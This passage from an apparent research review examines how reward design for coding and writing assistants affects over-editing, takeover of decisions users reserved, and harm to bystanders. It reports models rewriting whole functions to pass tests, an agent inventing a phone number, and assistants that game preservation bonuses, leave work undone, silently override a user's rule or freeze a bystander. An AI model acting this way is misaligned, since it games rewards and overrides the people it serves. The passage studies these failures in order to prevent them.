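The most serious objection is that a user may care about a predictable choice. If nearly every program charges the spare cent to the first person, Empower trains the assistant to write that rule, even if the woman has said she will write it herself. The method can't represent a decision the user has reserved, because it learns only from finished text, which doesn't record who wanted to write which part.

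This assistant only makes suggestions, so she can ignore the rule it offers and type her own. That protects her from having code changed without her knowledge. It protects her less well if she wanted to work out the rule before seeing an answer, like the novelist who lost his surprise to a continuation he hadn't written. A lower threshold would also help, but it would cause more interruptions.

The problem probably grows as language models improve, because at any fixed confidence threshold a better predictor leaves less for the user to write. A model that has read all of the woman's earlier programs might predict her rounding rule with 95% confidence, and an assistant trained on its estimates would no longer leave the rule to her. Whether she minds depends on whether she wanted to make the choice herself or only wanted it made her way, and the model's probabilities are the same in both cases.

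### Surprise that isn't a decision

The opposite objection is that a token can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the user's wishes. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers AI-written code that contained errors. Highlighting the tokens the model found least likely was no more useful than highlighting nothing. In one example, the highlighted token was a function's name, which could have been almost anything but wasn't wrong.

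Highlighting the tokens that other programmers had tended to edit did help people finish faster and make more targeted edits. This version relied on nine programmers who had already corrected the same pieces of code, so it wouldn't work on new code without much more data.

Vasconcelos and colleagues were helping people find errors rather than deciding when an assistant should stop, and an unnecessary stop is a smaller nuisance than a misleading highlight. Their result still suggests that records of what users change would be a better signal for Empower than a model's probabilities, because they more closely reflect what users care about. *R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) offers another option. It samples many programs that the user might have in mind and looks for a suggestion that would be useful across all of them, with the doubtful parts marked. Its estimates of uncertainty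 were more accurate than token probabilities, though a sampled program is still only a guess about what the user wants.

### From completing lines to building projects

Empower's experiments all involved completing code for competitive programming problems, which is a shrinking part of what people use coding assistants for. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) that agents can now carry out long development tasks, and that the main obstacle to their usefulness is increasingly how people communicate with them, supervise them and decide whether to trust them.

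Ellis and colleagues expect the idea to carry over to agents, which could take the steps that their user would predictably have taken and stop before any other step. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed a way to estimate empowerment from the situations that an agent's actions lead to, instead of from single tokens. They describe training agents on it as a promising direction for future work.

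The current algorithm wouldn't work on long tasks without changes. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, accumulates 14.5 bits of surprise, far above either threshold Ellis and colleagues used. It would have to stop dozens of times in code that contained no real decision. A version for agents would need to measure surprise for each decision, such as which database to use, and somebody would have to define what counts as a decision.

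A completion only adds text at the cursor, but an agent also changes existing files. Empower teaches an assistant when to stop writing. Penalties on editing are meant to teach it to leave finished work alone, which Empower doesn't do.

### Control for one person at another's expense

An assistant that gives its user more control can take control away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) call this *bystander disempowerment* in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They measure it as the bystander's effective empowerment with a reference assistant minus their effective empowerment with the trained one. In their experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

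The experiment used 400 small generated grids. In each, a user and a bystander walked towards changing goals while an assistant moved boxes to help the user. The assistant learned either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
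|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Neither objective rewarded harming the bystander. In one grid, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because moving it never helped the user.

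The last row shows how much the objective matters. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its estimate of the user's empowerment already allowed for a bystander moving at random.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the sum of both people's empowerment in 106 grids where the assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the grids and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. A grid of 25 squares is much simpler than a software project, but programmers share code much as the user and bystander share space. If the woman's function belongs to a library that her colleague maintains, an agent could give her more freedom by restructuring the library,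 but this could discard choices her colleague had made.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that mutual information has no clear connection to whether people can achieve their goals. Their alternative estimates how likely a person is to attain each of many possible goals, given how people realistically behave. Someone who can choose among four goals and be sure of attaining any of them has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of power. They then combine the power *I* of everyone affected:

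*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*)

where *ξ* controls how strongly inequality counts against the total. With *ξ* = 1, two people who have 2 bits each give a total of 1, while people with 3 bits and 1 bit give only 0.68. An assistant that moved one bit of power from the woman's colleague to her would therefore lower its own score.

This would discourage the behavior that Yang and colleagues found, but it wouldn't solve the rounding rule problem. Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid assuming that the assistant knows anyone's actual goals, so every possible goal counts equally, whether or not the person cares about it. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave the experiments to a companion paper.

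## Rewarding success and preserved decisions together

A developer can reward an assistant both for producing a successful artifact and for respecting the user's decisions. In code repair experiments, a penalty for large edits made working repairs much smaller, with little or no loss of success. Most models trained only to pass tests in the same experiments made fewer minimal repairs than before training, which is the best evidence that training on success alone can cause over-editing. However, edit size is only a proxy for respecting the user's decisions, and none of these experiments covered work that the user had reserved for herself.

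### Three ways to combine the aims

Let *S* be 1 if the artifact succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *P* be a score from 0 to 1 for how well the assistant respected the user's decisions. A developer could combine them in three ways:

- A weighted sum adds a bonus for preservation: *R* = *S* + *bP*, where *b* is the size of the bonus.
- A gate pays for success only if the assistant respected every decision: *R* = *S* if *P* = 1, and 0 otherwise.
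- A constraint maximizes average success while keeping average preservation above a minimum *m*: maximize E[*S*] subject to E[*P*] ≥ *m*.

In the bill-splitting example, each extra turn also lowers the reward by 0.05. Suppose *P* is 1 if the assistant leaves the rounding rule to the woman and 0 if it writes the rule itself. The table shows the resulting value of each strategy.

| Strategy | Success only | Bonus of 0.15 | Bonus of 0.15, paid only on success | Gate |
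|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write everything at once | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Ask, then write everything | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Ask, then leave the rule to the user | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Without a bonus, leaving the rule to her is worth 0.10 less than asking and then writing everything, so the bonus has to exceed 0.10 to change the best strategy. If the developer gives the bonus only when the function passes, the assistant receives it in only 80% of the conversations where it leaves the rule to her, so the bonus has to exceed 0.10 / 0.80, or 0.125.

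A bonus that is large enough at first may become too small as the assistant improves, even within a single training run. If the assistant learns to pass 97% of the time by asking and then writing everything, that strategy is worth 0.92. If the function still passes 80% of the time when the woman writes the rule, the bonus has to exceed 0.22, or 0.275 if it is given only when the function passes.

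A gate doesn't have this problem, because taking over earns nothing however good the function is. But the reward can become very rare. Suppose a larger task involves ten user decisions, and an untrained assistant respects each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. It would respect all ten in only about 11% of conversations, and about 40% of groups of eight conversations would contain none that could earn the reward. Within those groups, scores would differ only because of the turn penalty, so the assistant would learn from them to talk less.

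*ReLook* (2025), which trains models to write web pages, ran into a milder form of this problem. Its reward is zero if any required screenshot of the page fails to render, and only about 40% of pages rendered at the start of training. To address this, *ReLook* instructed the model in every prompt to write code that a browser can display, and the share of pages that rendered reached about 80% by the end. A developer could similarly list the user's decisions in the prompt, but the assistant might then learn to respect only those listed.

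With a constraint, the developer sets a minimum for average preservation instead of choosing the bonus directly. The training algorithm can raise the bonus whenever the average falls below that minimum, so the bonus stays large enough as the assistant improves. But a constraint on an average still allows some takeover. If the minimum is 0.9, the assistant does best by leaving the rule to the user in 90% of conversations and writing it in the other 10%. It would gain most by taking over from the users who are most likely to make mistakes, who may care about their decisions as much as anyone else.

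None of the training experiments below uses a constraint. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related design for personal assistants, in which an agent chooses how to help within limits that include consent and user control, but the paper does not test a reward.

### Training models to make smaller repairs

After finding that models over-edit short functions by default, Zhu and colleagues tried to train the habit away. They took a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and 4,141 programs into which they had put between one and ten bugs. The model attempted each repair 16 times. A failed repair scored −0.2, and a passing repair scored

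*r* = 0.1 − excess edit distance

This is a weighted sum that penalizes edits only when the repair passes. The penalty is large enough that a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scores worse than a failure. The repair described earlier, which corrected one wrong token and added 60 tokens of input checks, had an excess of about 0.37. It would score −0.27, so the model would have scored higher by leaving the bug in place.

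Zhu and colleagues tested the trained models on 20 kinds of bug that the training had not included.

| Reward | Pass rate | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.735 | 0.189 |
| Small edits only | 0.775 | 0.070 |
| Correctness and small edits | 0.782 | 0.050 |

The full reward produced smaller edits and a higher pass rate than rewarding correctness alone. This is partly because each program was correct until the researchers inserted the bugs, so a small edit was always enough to fix it, and penalizing large edits also steered the model towards the solution. Zhu and colleagues give this as the main reason the reward for small edits alone did so well. The two aims would conflict more in a task where success required discarding something the user had chosen.

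Adding more preservation terms doesn't always help. When Zhu and colleagues also penalized repairs that made the code's structure more complex, the excess rose to 0.151. They suspect their complexity measure is too coarse for small repairs.

Imitation worked less well than the reward. A model trained to copy minimal repairs fixed 93.2% of programs with familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8% of those with unfamiliar ones, and its score on a general coding benchmark fell by 14.9 points. Training with the full reward raised that score by 0.6 points. The preference for small edits also carried over to real bugs in Java programs, where the 4-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 after training, while its pass rate barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%.

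The table leaves out the untrained model, so it can't show whether training on correctness alone increased over-editing. An appendix gives the untrained model's excess as 0.089, but that comes from a separate experiment with exactly one bug per program. Scores there were lower in general, and the full reward gave 0.024, compared with 0.050 in the main experiment. If the untrained model's score differed by the same factor, it would have been about 0.19 in the main experiment, almost the same as the 0.189 after correctness-only training. That is a rough guess, but it shows why comparing 0.089 directly with 0.189 would be misleading.

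### Success training that increased over-editing

*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the missing comparison between rewarding only correctness and also penalizing large edits. The researchers trained two models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing chips. They trained a version of each model with each reward, using the same data and number of steps. In the tests, a repair counted as minimal if it passed and changed no more than the reference fix did.

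The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed with a minimal edit, followed by the percentage that passed at all.

| Model and language | Untrained | Correctness only | With edit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | 60.7 of 86.3 | 47.4 of 89.8 | 81.6 of 91.2 |
| 7B, Verilog | 36.7 of 57.4 | 8.5 of 68.4 | 68.1 of 68.7 |
| 3B, Python | 33.7 of 53.8 | 34.3 of 80.5 | 68.0 of 79.1 |
| 3B, Verilog | 34.1 of 45.9 | 18.6 of 47.9 | 37.4 of 52.6 |

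Training on correctness alone made minimal repairs rarer in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the smaller model on Python, the pass rate rose by 27 points while the rate of minimal repairs barely changed. The share of passing repairs that were minimal fell in all four cases.

On Python, the larger model's pass rate rose by only 3.5 points, while minimal repairs fell by 13 points. Newly solved problems can't explain a drop that large, so the model must have started making larger edits to some functions it had previously repaired with small ones.

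Ke and colleagues conclude that the model learned to make large changes to "hit" a correct solution without finding the bug. This is plausible because each training task described what the program should do, so the model could ignore the code it was given and write a new solution. The reward did not discourage this, and there was no user to object. The same reward might have a weaker effect in a large project, where a rewrite is harder to get right.

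In one example, a function received a number as text and had to round it to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero. The existing code checked for empty text but rounded halves in the wrong direction. The model trained on correctness alone replaced the whole function. Its version dropped the check and still rounded negative halves the wrong way. The model trained with the edit penalty fixed the bug by changing two lines.

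Correctness-only training on Python also increased over-editing in Verilog, a language not included in that training. The model's rate of minimal repairs in Verilog fell from 36.4% to 10.9%, and its pass rate fell from 57.1% to 48.8%. Some of the over-editing in finished coding assistants could therefore come from training for success on quite different tasks, though these results don't show how much.

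The edit penalty that Ke and colleagues used is much gentler than the one in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. A failed repair earns 0. A passing repair earns

*R* = 1 − *β* · *σ*(*z*)

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which its edit is larger than the average passing edit in the group, and *σ* squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. With *β* = 0.05, a passing repair always earns at least 0.95, so the model can never gain by leaving a bug in place. The penalty applies only when at least 80% of the attempts in a group pass, which is meant to let the model learn to fix a bug before it learns to fix it neatly.

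That small penalty was enough, and when Ke and colleagues raised *β* to 0.25, the larger model's pass rate on Python fell from 91.2% to 88.8% and its rate of minimal repairs fell from 81.6% to 77.9%. The 80% threshold seems to have mattered less than the size of the penalty, since applying the small penalty to every passing repair gave almost the same results (90.7% and 81.7%).

This is direct evidence that rewarding the finished artifact can increase over-editing, and that a preservation term can prevent it. The evidence comes from two small models in the same family, which repaired short programs in a single reply. No user took part, so the result applies to task takeover only to the extent that smaller edits indicate respect for a user's decisions.

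### Why a small edit isn't a respected decision

Small edits and preserved decisions often go together, since existing code records many of its author's choices. But a one-word edit could override the woman's decision about who pays the spare cent by changing "last" to "first". A large edit can respect every decision she has made, for example if she asks the assistant to split a long function into five short ones. And if she has left a gap for the rounding rule, the assistant can fill it with a single line, which a penalty on edits would barely count even though it is the takeover she minds most.

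Zhu and colleagues' reward also needs a reference fix for every training task, so someone must know the right answer in advance. The reward that Ke and colleagues used compares passing attempts only with one another, so it could work on tasks without a known smallest fix. But on those tasks it would favor the passing attempt that changed least, even if all of them changed too much.

### Rewards based on how people work

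Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MindCopilot*, tried a reward based on whether a writer would accept a suggestion. Their assistant proposes a short continuation whenever the writer pauses, and the writer can accept, edit or reject it. They define two measures:

- *Hierarchical Acceptance Rate* (HAR) is the share of suggestions that pass an ordered checklist. A language model compares each suggestion with a reference text, usually what the author really wrote next. It checks for basic faults such as repetition, then for format and style, and finally for topic, key details and intent.
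- *Knowledge-aware Editing Distance* (KED) estimates the effort of correcting a suggestion after accepting it. Correcting a fact or a line of reasoning counts for more than changing a few letters.

Fang and colleagues designed the checklist partly because simpler judges miss changes of meaning. One of their examples drops "some studies suggest" and turns a cautious claim into a flat one, much as Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps" from a student's essay. The checklist's verdicts matched those of experts in 69% to 82% of cases, depending on which model applied it, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.15 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect.

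Fang and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with HAR as its only reward. HAR rose from 1.5% to 8.3% when the model was given only the current text, and from 1.0% to 9.7% when it was also given the writer's responses to earlier suggestions. KED, which wasn't part of the reward, fell by about 15% in the first case and 22% in the second. They didn't test the trained model with people, and their study of 30 writers used GPT-5.1 instead.

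Under this reward, a suggestion that contradicts what the writer would have said gets zero reward. This protects the content of her choices, but not her wish to write the sentence herself. A rejected suggestion also gets zero, so the assistant isn't penalized for interrupting, even if nine suggestions in ten fail. By contrast, the Empower method of Ellis and colleagues trains an assistant to stop where the next words are hard to predict.

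Fang and colleagues took the reference texts from their study's logs and treated every accepted suggestion as what the writer wanted. If a writer accepted a sentence only because it was good enough, an assistant trained on these texts learns to produce more sentences like it.

### No reward for acting too soon

*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to stop agents from acting before they have the information they need. The paper first tests an 8-billion-parameter model on requests that lack a required value. The model noticed the gap in 95% of its responses but asked the user for the value in only 65%. In one case, it reasoned that it should ask for a phone number and then made one up.

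In this training setup, an agent receives no reward if it carries out the task before getting a missing value. If it asks first and then acts correctly, it receives 0.8, because each step before the action multiplies the reward by 0.8. An unnecessary extra action halves that to 0.4. This encourages the agent to ask when a value is missing and discourages needless steps.

Lu and colleagues also trained the models on pairs of nearly identical situations. The user has given the phone number in only one of them, so a reply that is right in one is wrong in the other. A second training signal favors words that fit the actual situation better than they fit its counterpart. Among responses where the model noticed the missing value, the share that correctly asked for it rose from 68.8% to 83.2%.

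The gate alone had a mixed effect. The table shows how often models of three sizes misused tools when no suitable tool was available.

| Model | Untrained | Outcome reward with the gate | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 49.9% | 54.7% | 44.1% |
| 8B | 59.8% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| 14B | 53.9% | 56.9% | 45.0% |

With the outcome reward alone, the models got better at deciding when to act, ask or decline on a separate benchmark, but they misused unavailable tools more often than before training. The increases were small, 2.4 to 4.8 points, but occurred at all three model sizes. A gate on one kind of premature action evidently doesn't guarantee restraint in general.

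Like the abstention reward described earlier, this gate covers missing information but not reserved decisions. A developer could still adapt its paired situations by training an assistant on two versions of the same request, one where the user reserves the rule and one where the user delegates it.

### Keeping track of what the user has decided

The closest published reward to a direct check on user decisions comes from *When Instructions Change* (2026). It tracks which of the user's instructions are still in force at each turn of a conversation, and scores the final response as

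*R* = share of active instructions followed − *λ* × share of revoked instructions still followed

Both shares weight some instructions more heavily than others. A program checks firm requirements such as length or format, and a language model grades softer ones such as tone. Without the second term, an assistant could earn full credit while still following an instruction that the user had withdrawn.

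Suppose the woman tells the assistant to use cents and leave the rounding rule to her, and withdraws an earlier request to sort the names. The assistant uses cents, but it also writes the rule and sorts the names. With equal weights and *λ* = 0.5, its reward is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If she later gets bored and asks it to write the rule, her earlier instruction counts as revoked, and leaving the rule unwritten would now lower its reward.

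This handles changes of mind better than a fixed list, but it covers only what the user has said. If her existing program stores money in cents and she never mentions it, there is no instruction to check.

Training on explicit constraints can help a model preserve earlier decisions. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), such training raised a model's benchmark scores by 6.3 points for keeping to earlier instructions and 14.4 points for editing the right version of a text. It also made the model overcautious about formatting. When asked to indent each line further than the last, the model put the lines inside a code block more often than before, and the block's unindented markers broke the pattern. Its success rate on that instruction fell from 56.9% to 33.3%.

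A reward for preserving user decisions would also need to cover choices built into existing work and choices reserved for later. The list below is an untested illustration of how such a reward might work.

| Decision | Status | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Store money in cents | Built into her program | The final code uses whole numbers for every amount |
| Who pays the spare cent | Reserved | She wrote the rule, or the code still has a marked gap for it |
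| Structure of the loop | Delegated | None, except that the assistant didn't ask about it |
| Wording of error messages | Delegated | None, except that the assistant didn't ask about it |

The check on cents needs only the final artifact, but the check on the rounding rule also needs a record of who typed what. *CM2* (2026) trains tool-using agents on checklists in which some items count only if the agent has already satisfied others. A developer could use this to require that the user agree before the assistant changes a data type.

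It also matters whether the score averages the decisions on such a list or adds them up. If *P* is the share of her two decisions that the assistant respected, leaving the rounding rule to her adds only 0.5 to *P*, so the bonus *b* has to exceed 0.20 instead of 0.10. With 20 equally weighted decisions, *b* would have to exceed 2, which is twice the reward for a working function. Adding up the respected decisions would keep the threshold at 0.10 regardless of how many decisions are on the list.

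### How preservation terms can fail

An assistant trained to consult the user may ask needless questions, as the model from Reflection AI did. The company responded with the two penalties described earlier, weighting each by how often human labelers agreed with the complaint. But the penalty for clarifying instead of answering could also fall on an assistant that rightly leaves something for the user. *SpeakRL* (2025) instead rewards clarifying questions for being relevant, specific and useful to the task. That should discourage vague questions, but even a precise question about the loop is a nuisance to a user who has delegated it.

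An assistant could also collect the bonus by offering trivial choices. Suppose it receives 0.12 for every decision it leaves to the user and loses 0.05 for every extra turn. Asking the woman to name a variable would add 0.07 to its reward. Leaving her the rounding rule would add only 0.02, after accounting for the extra turn and the lower chance of passing, so the assistant would have more reason to ask about names. Fixing the list of decisions before the conversation, and weighting them by how much she cares about each one, would remove this incentive but leave unforeseen decisions unprotected.

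An assistant can also score well on preservation by leaving work undone, because it overrides no decisions if it writes nothing. Even partial credit can encourage a model to leave work unfinished. In preliminary experiments for *COBALT* (2026), models rewarded in proportion to the tests they passed learned to keep producing partly correct programs. The eventual reward was 1 for passing every test and only 0.2 for passing at least half. The equivalent remedy for user decisions is to give the preservation bonus only if the artifact succeeds after the user has finished her part. But the assistant then loses both rewards if her mistake makes the artifact fail, so it has a reason to keep the work from users it considers unreliable.

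Penalties for unfinished work can create the opposite problem. In Deng and colleagues' travel-planning tasks, for example, an assistant that was still waiting for the traveler at the end scored zero, as did one that had neglected the task. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty for a commercial coding model that creates to-do items and leaves them unfinished. The penalty makes sense for the agent's own work, but if the list includes the user's "rounding rule", it would push the agent to write that too. To prevent this, the agent would need to mark which items belong to the user, but it could then avoid hard work by assigning it to her.

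A preservation term can also reward obeying a mistaken choice without comment. Suppose the woman rounds every share up, so that three people pay $100.02 for a $100.00 bill. An assistant that leaves her rule alone gets the full preservation bonus. If the developer gives the bonus only on success, the assistant loses it when the test fails, but it might then silently replace her rule. A better reward would also count a decision as respected if the assistant explained the problem and got her agreement before changing anything. This requires a simulated user who accepts good reasons and rejects bad ones. The assistant learns to talk people out of their decisions if the simulated user agrees too easily, and learns that explaining is pointless if the user never agrees, like the confident user in SWE-Touch.

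Finally, a preservation term can penalize help the user asked for. Many users want to hand over much of the work, and someone who requests a complete redesign expects a large edit. Zhu and colleagues leave redesigns and new features out of their study for this reason. Training on pairs of requests, in which the user reserves a decision in one and delegates it in the other, would teach the assistant to pay attention to the difference, but it would require more training data and a label for each decision. When a real user doesn't say who should make a decision, the assistant would fall back on the mix of wishes its simulated users had.
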